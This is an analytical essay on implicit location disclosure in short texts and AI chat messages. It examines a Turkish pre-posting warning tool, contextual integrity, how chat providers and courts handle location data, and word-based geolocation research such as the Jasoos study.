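# Implicit location disclosure in short texts and AI chats: do warnings before sending transfer?

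## What implicit location disclosure is, and the case for warning chat users about it

Implicit location disclosure means revealing a location in a text written for another purpose. For example, someone complained in a Turkish tweet, "I am very bored, nothing to do at home," and so told every reader that they were at home at that moment. The same can happen in a request to a chatbot. In an invented example, a user writes, "Write a short apology to my manager. The ferries are off because of fog, so I'm stuck on the Asian side and will miss the ten o'clock meeting." The user wanted an apology, but also told the company behind the chatbot that they were in Istanbul, east of the Bosphorus, that morning, although neither this message nor the tweet contains an address or the name of a city.

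The tweet is an example from Yavuz and Abul's *Implicit Location Sharing Detection in Social Media from Short Turkish Text* (2015). They built a browser extension that warned Twitter users before they posted tweets that implicitly disclosed their location. It is natural to want the same warning for chatbot users, but whether it would help them depends on several things that were easy to overlook on Twitter.

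### Explicit and implicit disclosure

Disclosure is explicit when the writer means to share their location, for example by adding a GPS tag to a post or checking in on Foursquare, an app for announcing the venue you're at. Yavuz and Abul collected roughly 537,000 Turkish tweets, of which about 5% shared a location this way, mostly through Foursquare. They assumed these writers knew they were disclosing their location, and excluded those tweets from their study. They kept tweets that reveal a location as a by-product, such as a complaint about tired feet after walking around the shops in Armada, a mall in Ankara whose address anyone can quickly look up.

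A location cue is any word, topic or habit of language that makes some places more likely than others to be the writer's location. "Armada" is a strong cue by itself, while "ferries" is weak but becomes strong when it appears with "the Asian side".

Whether a disclosure is implicit depends on the writer's purpose, which a reader has to guess. Yavuz and Abul count "I am going to Avlu restaurant right now" as a disclosing tweet, but its writer may well have been telling friends where to come. They also tend to treat "implicit" and "unnoticed" as the same thing. But someone who mentions a mall in passing, knows that this reveals where they are, and doesn't mind has still disclosed their location implicitly, and would learn nothing from a warning.

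### Which location, and how exactly

"Location" covers at least three facts about a person: where they are at a given time (whereabouts), the country, region or town where they live (residence), and where they were born. Someone may live or travel far from their place of birth, and can still use a dialect word from childhood after thirty years abroad. The ferry message reveals whereabouts directly but only suggests residence, since a visitor on a work trip could have written it.

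Each of these facts can also be given at different levels of detail, from country to city to street address. "At home" reveals almost nothing to a reader who doesn't know the address, but it gives an exact location to one who does, and could tell a burglar that the house is occupied.

Research often measures one of these things and is then cited as evidence for another. Yavuz and Abul applied a single label to tweets that mention a city, a restaurant, a university or home. One tweet they count as disclosing says the writer misses swimming in Izmir, which suggests, if anything, that the writer is somewhere else. They also warn that strangers could learn a user's home address, then cite a finding that Foursquare data reveal people's home location with 77% accuracy to within 20 kilometres. A circle with that radius covers about 1,250 square kilometres, more than the land area of New York City.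 The finding shows that the data can reveal roughly which city someone lives in, but not their address or where they are at a given moment.

People care how much detail a disclosure gives about their location, but finer detail doesn't always bother them more. Martin and Nissenbaum (2020), in *What Is It About Location?*, asked a nationally representative sample of 1,500 people to rate scenarios in which somebody collects location data. Across their studies, respondents reacted much more strongly to tracking that revealed a meaningful place, such as home, work or a shop, than to tracking described as GPS coordinates. The length of the tracking also stopped mattering once a scenario stated what the collector had inferred from it. Messages in ordinary language often mention meaningful places and rarely contain coordinates.

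### Who learns the location

Strangers can read a public tweet, and Yavuz and Abul worried about employers checking up on staff, advertisers, and thieves looking for an empty house. These readers can see the tweet's words, the writer's profile and older posts, but not the internet address the tweet was posted from. They no longer need to know Ankara to infer where the writer is, because language models are good at attribute inference, which means working out a personal fact, such as residence, from text that does not state it.

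A chat message goes first to the provider, the company that runs the assistant, along with the internet address of the user's device. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the ChatGPT provider works out the device's general area from this address and gets a more precise location from the device if the user allows it. Location obtained in this way, rather than from the user's words, is called location metadata.

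What happens after that varies by provider and by feature. OpenAI's policy allows it to disclose data to service providers, government authorities and, in limited form, marketing partners. When ChatGPT searches the web, it sends a rewritten query to an outside search company. In OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, for example, a question about good restaurants nearby becomes "top restaurants San Francisco", with the city taken from the user's IP address. The search company gets the city but not the IP address or account details.

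People may read chats as well. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, a survey of privacy risks in language models, point out that Google tells users of its Gemini assistant that human reviewers read some of their conversations. A proposed class action against OpenAI alleges that staff at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Academic researchers also study collections of real conversations, such as WildChat. Some exposure is accidental. Mireshghallah and Li describe a database containing chat histories that the Chinese company DeepSeek left open to the internet in January 2025, and more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok that became searchable online because users had pressed a share button.

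Courts are perhaps the audience users are least likely to think of. In November 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT logs to newspapers that were suing it for copyright infringement. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but the judge thought it had not explained the risk, given a protective order on the material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the court rejected OpenAI's offer to search for conversations involving the newspapers and hand over only those. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards the court relied on: a sample of 20 million logs instead of tens of billions, the protective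 order, and de-identification. De-identification works well for names and account numbers, but a remark that implies a location, such as one about fog on the ferries, is harder to catch.

So the typical reader of a tweet is a stranger who has little information beyond the text, while a chat first reaches a company that has much more. If strangers ever read the chat, they do so later, through routes the user cannot see.

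### When it is proper for a location to travel

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting. By this test, patients can tell doctors about their symptoms and tenants can tell landlords about their income without losing privacy, but privacy suffers if a landlord learns about a tenant's symptoms. A user who types the name of a city to get a weather forecast loses no privacy either, whereas defining privacy as secrecy would count every such transfer as a loss.

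Comparing information flows requires describing each one completely. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, names five parameters: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is, and on what terms it moves (the "transmission principle"). Suppose a user asks an assistant which pharmacy in Kadıköy, a district of Istanbul, is open tonight, and the provider then sells that information.

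| Parameter | User asks about pharmacies | Provider sells the fact on |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user | The provider |
| Recipient | The provider | An advertiser |
| Subject | The user | The user |
| Information type | District where the user is | District where the user is |
| Transmission principle | For answering this question | For payment |

The flow in the left column is proper because nobody can recommend a pharmacy without knowing where to look, but the flow in the right column breaks the terms on which the user gave the information. Both columns involve the same fact about the same person, so a rule based only on how sensitive a district is could not distinguish the two flows.

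OpenAI denies doing what the right-hand column describes. It began showing advertisements to some US users in February 2026 and had extended them to the United Kingdom, Japan, Brazil and other countries by August, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). According to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the current conversation and the user's general location help determine which advertisement appears. The advertiser receives only totals of views and clicks, unless the user chooses to write to the advertiser through the advertisement. The location goes to the same recipient but is used for a different purpose. This is still a different flow on Nissenbaum's scheme, because the user mentioned Kadıköy to find a pharmacy.

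Some evidence suggests that people do judge in this way. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users conclusions that software had drawn about them from their own chat histories. Participants rated their comfort with different uses of these conclusions, averaging 3.75 out of 5 for the platform improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers targeting them, and 2.34 for outside tools acting on their behalf. The sample was small, the participants knew AI well, and the conclusions ranged from interests to relationships rather than focusing on location. Each question also paired one recipient with one use, so the ratings can't show whether people objected to advertisers having the conclusions or to being targeted with ads. Martin and Nissenbaum found that the recipient also mattered for location data, with respondents consistently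 objecting most to data brokers, companies that gather personal data from many sources.

American law instead depends mostly on whether users were notified and agreed. In August 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit by a ChatGPT user who claims that it disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. The company argued that she had consented to terms stating that prompts may go to third parties, as Wendy Davis reported in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Nissenbaum calls this approach procedural because it accepts any practice as long as users are notified. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes her alternative, contextual integrity, as possibly the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science, while US state laws still rest largely on notice and choice.

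### The argument for moving the warning to chat

The Twitter tool is an example of detect-and-warn, in which software checks a message before the writer sends it and alerts them if it finds a location cue. The argument that the same approach would protect chat users has five premises.

1. Writers disclose location without noticing.
2. Software can recognise the cue from the message the writer is typing.
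3. That message is the route by which the location gets out.
4. A warned writer changes the message.
5. The change removes the location without spoiling the request.

If all five hold, a warning before sending stops some users from revealing locations they would otherwise have disclosed, and they still receive a useful answer.

The ferry message shows why all of them are needed. If the writer already knew that it pointed to Istanbul, they learn nothing from the warning. If the writer didn't know but the software looks only for city names, no warning appears, because the message doesn't contain one. (A detector that flagged every mention of transport would catch it, but would also interrupt a great many harmless messages.) Even if a warning appears, the provider may already have the city from the internet address or from the assistant's memory, which stores facts and past chats for use in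 later conversations. Editing the message would then not hide the city from the provider. The writer may also be running late and send the message anyway. Or they may delete only "on the Asian side", and the fog and the ferries would still narrow the location to a handful of port cities. Deleting the whole sentence would remove those clues, but also the writer's excuse for being late.

Premises 3 and 5 were easy to take for granted on Twitter. A stranger who reads a tweet can't see the writer's internet address, so the text is much of what the writer has to protect from that reader. Someone who tweets a complaint about boredom doesn't need a reply, so they lose little by cutting the word "home" or not posting the tweet. But the recipient of a chat message knows more about the writer than a stranger on Twitter does, and the writer wants a useful response.

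A warning can also fail for most messages even if each step usually succeeds. Among messages that disclose a location, *p*₁ is the share whose writers had not noticed. Of those, *p*₂ is the share that the software catches, *p*₃ is the share of the caught messages in which the message was the only route, and so on, with each share taken only from the messages that passed the previous step. The warning then works for *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ of the disclosing messages. If each share were 80%, a figure used only for illustration, the product would be about 33%. If any one share is close to zero, the warning works for almost none of the messages.

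## A tool that warned Twitter users before they posted

The Twitter tool gives a figure for only one of the five shares, *p*₂, the share of disclosures that software catches. Yavuz and Abul assumed that many writers disclose their location without noticing, and they did not measure what people do after a warning.

The tool was meant to reach people earlier than two existing websites, which showed users what they had already disclosed in public tweets. Please Rob Me searched a person's timeline for check-ins, and GeoSocial Footprint mapped where a Twitter user had been. A warning before posting has to be based on the draft, just before the user posts it.

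### Five hundred tweets and six features

Yavuz and Abul hand-picked 500 tweets from their collection of 537,127, written by 1,813 users in Turkey. They chose 250 that they judged to disclose a location implicitly and 250 they judged harmless. They counted a tweet as disclosing if it mentioned a city or a specific place, including home, and put tweets about politics or football in the harmless group.

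This selection makes the task easier than it would be on a real timeline. Software can easily tell a complaint about a referee from a complaint about a hot classroom. The sample contains few of the hard cases, which are tweets that name a place where the writer isn't. The even split is also artificial, so the results can't show how often a warning would be right in real use.

The researchers then reduced each tweet to six yes-or-no features, which software could check automatically.

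| Feature | What the software looks for | Tweets that have it | Disclosing tweets among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The endings *-deyim* and *-dayım* ("I am at") | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | A word ending in *-de* or *-da* ("at", "in") | 158 | 97 |
| 3 | One of 48 place words, such as *okul* (school) or *ev* (house) | 248 | 191 |
| 4 | The name of one of 81 Turkish cities | 178 | 158 |
| 5 | One of 6,560 venue names | 366 | 228 |
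| 6 | One of 18 verb forms, such as *geldik* ("we came") | 94 | 89 |

The verbs are the most reliable sign of disclosure. Apart from the rare "I am at" endings, the weakest sign is a word ending in *-de* or *-da*, partly because Turkish also uses these endings in phrases that aren't about places, such as *şu anda* ("right now"). The venue names are barely more reliable, and they matched 138 of the 250 harmless tweets. The list of names came from the tweets that Foursquare generates when someone checks in ("I'm at Marco Pascha in Ankara"). Foursquare's users could add places themselves, so the list probably includes many everyday words.

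To turn the features into a detector, Yavuz and Abul tried 73 classifiers in Weka, a free machine-learning toolkit. The best was J48graft, which learns a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a classification. It classified 87.6% of the tweets correctly in ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data, tests on the rest, and repeats this until every tweet has been tested once. Two other classifiers reached 87.4%, or one fewer correct tweet out of 500.

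The 87.6% is probably a little too high. The researchers used these 500 tweets both to devise the features and to choose the best of the 73 classifiers, and cross-validation doesn't correct for either.

### What sets off the warning

The finished tree uses only five of the six features. In words, it works like this:

1. If the tweet contains a city name, check it for a venue name. Warn if there is one, and stay silent if there isn't.
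2. If there is no city name, look for one of the 18 verb forms. Warn if there is one.
3. If there is no such verb either, look for one of the 48 place words. Stay silent if there is none.
4. If there is a place word, check whether any word ends in *-de* or *-da*. Warn if one does, and stay silent otherwise.

The tool warns about the complaint of being bored at home because *evde*, "at home", is a place word with the ending it looks for. It also warns about "Class is too hot at the school" because of *okulda*, "at the school", and about "We came to my mother's house" because of *geldik*, "we came".

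Yavuz and Abul give *Ev çok dağınık*, "The house is so messy", as an example of a tweet that discloses where the writer is, but it gets no warning. It has a place word, but no city, no listed verb and no word ending in *-de* or *-da*.

A more surprising failure is "Because of the exams I am at school once again." The Turkish word for "I am at school" is *okuldayım*, which ends in *-dayım* and not in *-da*. If the software looks for *-da* only at the end of a word, as the researchers describe, the tweet gets no warning. Feature 1 would have caught it, but the tree doesn't use feature 1. The extension therefore warns someone who complains that school is hot, and stays silent when someone writes outright that they are there. The likely reason is that only four tweets in the sample had the "I am at" endings, and two of those were harmless. (As separate words, *dayım* means "my uncle" and *deyim*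 means "idiom", which may be where the harmless ones came from.)

It is not clear whether the extension would catch the tweet about tired feet in the Armada shopping mall, one of the paper's main examples of an unnoticed disclosure. The tree uses the venue list only when a tweet contains a city name, and this one doesn't. The ending *-da* in *Armada'da* counts only if the tweet also has one of the 48 place words. The tweet contains *mağaza*, "shop", which could well be on the list, but the paper prints only six of the words. It doesn't print the full list of verbs either, so a form of "walk around" might also trigger the warning. The mall's name gives the location away, but the tree uses only its ending. A second example, "We came to Armada to dine", does get a warning, but only because of "we came", so it would get one even if the writer had named a different place.

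The venue check makes little difference for tweets that name a city, because 171 of the 178 such tweets in the sample also matched a venue name. "Nothing to do in Ankara" and the tweet about missing swimming in Izmir would therefore probably both get a warning.

### How many disclosures it catches

Yavuz and Abul report only accuracy, which doesn't distinguish missed disclosures from false alarms. But their paper includes the decision tree, showing how many tweets end up at each verdict and how many of those are errors, so the number of each type of error can be calculated.

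| What the tweet contains | Verdict | Tweets | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| City name and venue name | Warn | 171 | 14 |
| City name, no venue name | Silent | 7 | 1 |
| No city name, but a listed verb | Warn | 49 | 5 |
| Only a place word, with a *-de* or *-da* ending in the tweet | Warn | 43 | 15 |
| Only a place word, without such an ending | Silent | 55 | 17 |
| No city name, listed verb or place word | Silent | 175 | 3 |

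The extension would warn on 263 of the 500 tweets. Of these warnings, 229 are correct and 34 are false alarms. It misses 21 disclosing tweets. Its recall, the share of disclosing tweets that it flags, is 229 out of 250, or 91.6%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless tweets that it flags, is 34 out of 250, or 13.6%. These figures come from the same tweets the algorithm used to build the tree, so they would probably be somewhat worse on new tweets.

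The recall also depends heavily on city names. Of the 250 disclosing tweets, 158 name a city, and the tree catches 157 of those. It catches 72 of the other 92, or 78%. Those 92 include the kind of tweet that motivated the project, in which someone complains about home or school without thinking of it as sharing a location. A writer who types "Ankara" is more likely to realise they have mentioned a place.

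City names also cause false alarms among the harmless tweets. Of the 20 that name a city, the tree flags 14. Twenty tweets are too few for a reliable rate, but the pattern makes sense because, once the tree finds a city name, it doesn't check the verb, the tense or anything else that might show whether the writer is in that city.

### The warning itself

The extension ran in the Chrome browser, and users could switch it on and off. It checked a tweet when the writer moved the pointer over the *Tweetle* ("Tweet") button. If the tree flagged the tweet, an icon and the warning "You may be sharing your location!" appeared above the text. The warning didn't identify the word that had triggered it or suggest another wording. If the tree had caught the messy-house tweet, the writer would have had to work out what was wrong with the word "house".

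Yavuz and Abul suggest that the tool could help people check what they share and teach them about location privacy, but they report no user test of the warning and have no data on whether anyone who saw it changed a tweet. Yavuz and Abul (2016) published a workshop version a year later, *Implicit location sharing detection in social media turkish text messaging*. Its abstract describes the same approach and browser add-on, and also mentions no user test. The project is evidence that software can recognise many tweets that disclose a location, at least in a sample like this one. It does not show whether warned writers edit their messages or whether their edits remove the location.

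### Mentioning a place and being there

The 91.6% is also only as reliable as the labels behind it. The Izmir tweet counts as a disclosure because it names a city, though its writer is probably somewhere else. The label could be defended on the grounds that a burglar who knows the writer lives in Izmir would learn that the writer is away. But the tweet would then disclose an absence, and a warning that "you may be sharing your location" would alert the writer to the wrong risk.

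Doudagiri, Vempala and Blanco labelled such cases more carefully in *Annotating If Authors of Tweets are Located in the Locations They Tweet*, which gives "I miss living in Kerman" as an example of a past location. Two graduate students judged 1,200 mentions of places in tweets from California, deciding whether the writer was in the place during each of five periods: more than a day before posting, within the day before, at the moment of posting, within the day after, and later than that. They could answer "certainly", "probably" or "unknown".

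One of the tweets reads "Just got home from Vegas and I'm cooking omg". The students were certain that the writer had been in Las Vegas and was no longer there. A detector that looks for city names would flag "Vegas", but "home" is the word that reveals where the writer is now. Overall, about one mention in five gave no information about where the writer was, and the students chose "unknown" for the writer's location at the moment of posting more than 40% of the time.

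Earlier software than the Turkish tool also attempted this distinction. In 2014, Li and Sun's *Fine-Grained Location Extraction from Tweets with Temporal Awareness* presented a system called Petar, which finds venues in tweets from Singapore and labels each one as a place the writer has visited, is at now, or is about to visit. Petar was meant to help others use this information, rather than to warn the writer about disclosing it. If someone tweets that they are going to see a film at a particular cinema, for example, a nearby restaurant could send them an offer.

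Like the Turkish researchers, Li and Sun built their list of venues from Foursquare check-ins, and they show how unreliable such a list is by itself. It contained "popular", the short name of a bookshop, and "mac", which can mean McDonald's or a computer. Annotators who had lived in Singapore for more than ten years checked 3,977 matches and found that 1,801 didn't refer to a place and 120 were unclear. The remaining 2,056 were 307 past visits, 1,202 current locations and 547 planned visits. A tool that warned "you are sharing where you are" at every match would have been correct for about 30% of them.

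Petar improves on this by using the words around each match. It checks the tense and distance of the nearest verb, phrases such as "off to", and 36 time words such as "tomorrow" and "was". It also groups words that occur in similar contexts, so "shud" and "shld" count as "should". The final step is a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels the words of a sentence as a sequence instead of one at a time. In a tweet that mentions "Thai express today, suki sushi tomorrow", the correct labels are a current location for the first restaurant and a planned visit for the second.

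Petar was better at finding places than at working out the timing. It found 84% of the real venue mentions, and 91% of the mentions it picked out were real. For current locations, it found 71% and was right 68% of the time. For past visits, the figures were only 36% and 53%. Li and Sun point out that they had few examples of past visits, and that a single tweet in broken English often doesn't make the past tense clear. The annotators had more context, since they could also read the two tweets before and the two after.

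Past and planned visits matter for privacy too. Where the annotators could work out the timing, more than 90% of these visits were within a day of the tweet, and about half were within two hours. A thief could learn from a tweet about dinner plans when the writer will be out. A warning that distinguished between past, current and planned visits could be more useful than the Turkish one, for instance by telling the writer that the tweet shows where they will be tonight.

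### Rules about who is where

A thesis from the same year as the Turkish tool takes a simpler route to the same distinction. Nguyen (2015), in *Anonymizing Private Phrases and Detecting Disclosure in Online Social Networks*, describes a detector for English that contains no learned classifier of its own, only rules applied to the output of existing language tools. It corrects the spelling of the message, finds the place names, and extracts every phrase that starts with "I" and ends with a place name. Then it applies three tests:

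- A phrase with a negative word is harmless, as in "I'm not from California".
- A phrase with a verb of wanting, thinking, telling, buying or the like is harmless, as in "I really want to fly out to Los Angeles".
- Of the phrases that remain, those with a verb of being or motion disclose a location, as in "I live in Seattle".

If any phrase meets the last condition, the system notifies the user. These rules would treat an English version of the Izmir tweet as harmless if the verb lists classify "miss" as an emotion.

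Nguyen tested the detector on 2,817 tweets, 1,150 of which had been manually labeled as disclosing the writer's location. The rules caught 923 of these (a recall of 80.3%) and wrongly flagged 197 of the 1,667 other tweets (a false-alarm rate of 11.8%). Overall accuracy was 84.95%.

The accuracy is lower than the Turkish tool's 87.6%, but the test was harder. Every tweet contained "I" and a place name, so the detector couldn't raise its accuracy by recognising that a tweet was about football. The fairest comparison is with the Turkish tweets that name a city. The decision tree flagged 14 of the 20 harmless tweets in that group, while Nguyen's rules flagged about one in eight harmless tweets in their own test. The languages and labels differ and the Turkish group is tiny, but looking at the verb seems to help a great deal.

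A classifier trained on the words of the same English tweets was less accurate overall, at 79.3%, and made different errors. It raised only 9 false alarms but missed half of the disclosures. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which detector would make the better warning, because that also depends on how harmful an interruption is compared with a missed disclosure.

The largest group of the detector's errors, about 30%, involves meaning that lies outside the extracted phrase. In Nguyen's example, "I wish I could teleport to South Beach," the detector also examines the shorter phrase that begins at the second "I", which leaves out "wish". Another 19% of the errors come from tweets that mention the place before the word "I". The detector also made an error on a remark that the sitcom *I Love Lucy* was on, with its characters on their way to California, because the title begins with "I".

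The rules also depend on English grammar and on place names. A tweet about being bored at home names no place, so the tool would not flag it. Nguyen expects the rules to be easy to adapt to other languages, but Turkish would require a substantial rewrite, since it usually leaves out the word for "I" and marks the person with an ending.

Researchers can now write the same distinction into a language model's prompt in plain English. *GraphProfiler* (2026), a system for inferring personal attributes from a user's texts, includes a prompt that instructs the model to separate the user's current residence from travel, childhood, family origin and nostalgia, and to favour signs of daily life such as rent, a commute or "my city". A model that follows these instructions should not conclude from the Izmir tweet alone that the writer lives in Izmir. But the prompt covers only residence, so the model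 would also set aside a holiday tweet that reveals exactly where someone is at that moment.

### What a single tweet can't settle

Even a good detector can't always tell from a tweet's text whether the writer is in the place mentioned. Xiao and Blanco (2022), in *Are People Located in the Places They Mention in Their Tweets?*, asked crowdworkers whether the writers of 6,540 tweets with pictures were in the US city they mentioned. Workers who saw only the text placed the writer in the city in 81% of cases. When the picture was included, this fell to 51%. One tweet seemed to come from someone celebrating Memorial Day in Raleigh, but the picture showed that it was an advertisement. People who label tweets from the text alone, as Yavuz and Abul apparently did, may therefore overcount disclosures.

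Neighbouring tweets also change people's answers. In *Context Helps Determine Spatial Knowledge from Tweets*, Xiao, Huang and Blanco (2023) took 3,494 of these tweets and showed workers the three tweets before and the three after each one. A quarter of the "yes" answers changed to "no", and 61% of the "no" answers (which had meant "I cannot tell") changed to "yes". One tweet looked like a news report about Philadelphia, but the next day its writer mentioned a bedroom in the south of the city.

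A warning that comes before posting can't use evidence from later tweets, because they don't exist yet. Xiao and colleagues also trained a model built on BERT, a language model from 2018, to make the same judgement from the text. Given the single tweet, it did no better than answering "yes" every time, which was right in 68% of cases. Adding only the earlier tweets, which a tool could read before posting, brought no improvement. With both earlier and later tweets, the model began to recognise some of the "no" cases, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.55 to 0.63, although its accuracy fell to 65%. Today's models would probably get more out of the earlier tweets, but they still couldn't use the later ones.

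## How ordinary words give away a place

The Turkish browser tool and Nguyen's rules look for words that refer to places, such as a city name or "school". A tweet can reveal its writer's location without any such word. On 16 December 2016, someone in Ames, Iowa, tweeted "Another semester". For *No Place to Hide*, Rusert, Khalid and colleagues (2019) built software that picked Ames out of 416 Iowa cities because of the word "semester". Ames has a large university, and many of its students were probably tweeting about the end of term that week.

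This software predates the wide use of large language models. It only counts how often people in each place use each word, and doesn't understand sentences.

### Why a list of place names is not enough

Looking up a text's words in a gazetteer, a database of place names, misses many locations on Twitter. *Text-Based Twitter User Geolocation Prediction* (Han, Cook and Baldwin, 2014) explains that many people never name a listed place in their tweets, and those who do may write "melbo" for Melbourne.

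Gazetteers also return locations for text that names no real place. In 2011, Hecht, Hong and colleagues, in *Tweets from Justin Bieber's Heart*, ran 1,380 entries from the location field of Twitter profiles, none containing a real location, through Yahoo's place-lookup service. It returned coordinates for 82% of them, putting "Middle Earth" in Texas and "Wherever yo mama at" in Siberia. Even a real place name can be ambiguous. Priedhorsky, Culotta and Del Valle (2013), in *Inferring the Origin Locations of Tweets with Quantitative Confidence*, mapped tweets by people with "washington" in their profile location and found one cluster around the capital and another in the state.

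Han, Cook and Baldwin (2012), in *Geolocation Prediction in Social Media Data by Finding Location Indicative Words*, measured how much a statistical method improves on looking up names. They tried to work out where 10,000 North American users lived from their collected tweets. Yahoo's Placemaker, which looks for place names, came within 161 kilometres of the right city for 15% of users. A method that had learned which words people use in each city did so for 45%. (The comparison is a little unfair to Placemaker, which searched the whole world, while the other method considered only North American cities.)

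### Location-indicative words

A text can give away a place through what Han and colleagues call location-indicative words, which have an explicit or implicit link to a particular location. These include place names, but also words like "yinz", which people in Pittsburgh use to refer to locals.

To find such words, a researcher needs many tweets whose city is known. The simplest test is to divide the number of cities by the number in which people use the word. With 3,000 cities, a word used in only five scores 600, and a word used in all of them scores 1. But this test favours words so rare that they hardly ever help.

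The measure that worked best in the 2012 study was the information gain ratio:

IGR(*w*) = [H(*C*) − H(*C* | *w*)] / IV(*w*)

H(*C*) is the uncertainty (entropy) about which city a user lives in, and H(*C* | *w*) is the uncertainty that remains once you know whether the user writes the word *w*. The difference is how much you learn about the city from the word. IV(*w*) is the uncertainty about whether a user writes the word. Dividing the difference by IV(*w*) ranks words that few people use above common words that are equally informative about the city.

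Han and colleagues chose nine words to illustrate the measure, and calculated these scores from tweets in English from around the world:

| Word | Where people use it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| yinz | Pittsburgh | 0.287 |
| tram | Cities such as Melbourne, Vienna and Prague | 0.188 |
| hoagie (a sandwich) | Mainly Philadelphia | 0.183 |
| dippy (a style of fried egg) | Pittsburgh | 0.169 |
| ferry | Cities such as Seattle, New York and Sydney | 0.125 |
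| chinatown | Many large cities | 0.107 |
| today | Everywhere | 0.027 |
| iphone | Everywhere | 0.012 |
| twitter | Everywhere | 0.005 |

People use "tram" in many more cities than "hoagie", but "tram" scores higher because it is about ten times as common. The scores don't clearly separate local words from ordinary ones. "Ferry", the weak cue in the message about fog in Istanbul, falls in between.

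The words at the bottom of such a ranking make location estimates less accurate. When Han and colleagues dropped the lowest-ranked 12% of words from their North American model, the share of users it placed within 161 kilometres of their actual location rose from 31% to 45%.

Hecht and colleagues had already found that simple word counts reveal a good deal about where people live. They sorted the most telling words into four groups: nearby place names, sport, current events and regional slang, such as "hella" in California. Users in Colorado were 41 times as likely to write "elk" as users in the average other state, and users in Louisiana were 15 times as likely to write "crawfish". Given equal numbers of users from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, their classifier chose the right country 72.7% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Among 18 US states, it chose correctly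 30.3% of the time, against 5.6% for random guessing. With a more realistic mix of 82.1% American users, it chose the right country 88.9% of the time, a much smaller gain over always guessing "United States".

Hecht and colleagues were more broadly interested in people who don't say where they are. Of 10,000 profiles they examined, 18% had an empty location field and 16% had something that wasn't a real location, such as "Justin Biebers heart" or "not telling you". They could test the classifier only on users who had given a real location, because they needed a correct answer to compare with its guess. They assume that the others tweet in much the same way. That seems reasonable for people who write things like "Justin Biebers heart", but someone who writes "not telling you" may also be more careful about what they tweet.

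### Locating a tweet without place names

Rusert and colleagues designed their study around such a careful person, who has turned off location services, keeps place names out of tweets and profile, and hides their list of friends. In their threat model (a description of what an attacker knows and wants), the attacker sees only the text of a tweet, but also has a large collection of geotagged tweets, including some from people who don't mind sharing their location. Hecht and Han had combined many tweets by each person to infer residence, but this attacker tries to infer whereabouts, meaning the city from which someone sent a single tweet.

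The researchers used about 3.3 million geotagged tweets from Iowa, Colorado, Wisconsin and Oregon. To imitate the careful user, they removed every tweet from the test set that contained a word from a US government gazetteer, which lists parks, schools, churches and streams as well as cities. About 60% of the tweets remained. They kept tweets with place names in the training data because a real attacker would have them too. A tweet about the Chicago Gospel Music Festival could not be a test case, but it could still help the software learn where people write "gospel".

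Their software, Jasoos (Urdu and Hindi for "spy"), considers only nouns and hashtags. It finds "Badgers," for example, which isn't in the gazetteer. People in Madison, Wisconsin, write the word unusually often because it is the name of a college sports team there.

Jasoos is a variant of Naive Bayes, a standard method that starts with each city's share of all tweets and adjusts it for every word in the message:

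score(city) = P(city) × [P(word₁ | city) / P(word₁)] × [P(word₂ | city) / P(word₂)] × …

Each ratio compares how common a word is in the city with how common it is overall. The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of each other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker is choosing between Madison and Milwaukee, each of which produces half of the tweets. The tweet is "Car parked, family here, popcorn bought, go Badgers". The attacker's geotagged tweets contain these nouns at the following rates:

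| Noun | Uses per 10,000 nouns in Madison | Uses per 10,000 nouns in Milwaukee | Ratio for Madison | Ratio for Milwaukee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| badgers | 9 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| car | 4 | 6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| family | 4 | 6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| popcorn | 4 | 6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The overall rate for "badgers" is 6, the average of 9 in Madison and 3 in Milwaukee, so its ratio is 9/6 = 1.5 for Madison and 3/6 = 0.5 for Milwaukee. If the tweet contained only this noun, Madison would score 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and Milwaukee 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But the other three nouns are slightly more common in Milwaukee, each with a ratio of 0.8 for Madison and 1.2 for Milwaukee. With all four nouns, Madison scores 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.8³ = 0.384 and Milwaukee 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.2³ = 0.432, so standard Naive Bayes predicts Milwaukee.

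Jasoos instead uses only the highest ratio for each city. Madison then scores 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and Milwaukee 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, so Jasoos ranks Madison first. Several weak clues can no longer outweigh one strong one. In tests on Iowa and Colorado tweets, this version ranked the right city first 8 percentage points more often than standard Naive Bayes.

Some words point to a place only briefly. In the summer of 2017, people wrote "nationals" mostly in Knoxville, Iowa, because of a motor race there. In October they wrote it all over the state, because the Washington Nationals were playing baseball against the Chicago Cubs. Jasoos therefore ranks the cities twice, once using tweets from the whole period and once using only those from the same day. In its strict setting, it guesses only if the same city tops both rankings.

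Rusert and colleagues report that their best configuration found the right city for about 12% to 25% of the test tweets, depending on the state. Their counts for each state imply a wider range, from 8% in Wisconsin to 31% in Colorado. In many of the misses, the right city still ranked near the top. The software typically ranked three other cities above the right one in Colorado and Oregon, eight in Iowa, and 16 in Wisconsin, which has the most cities.

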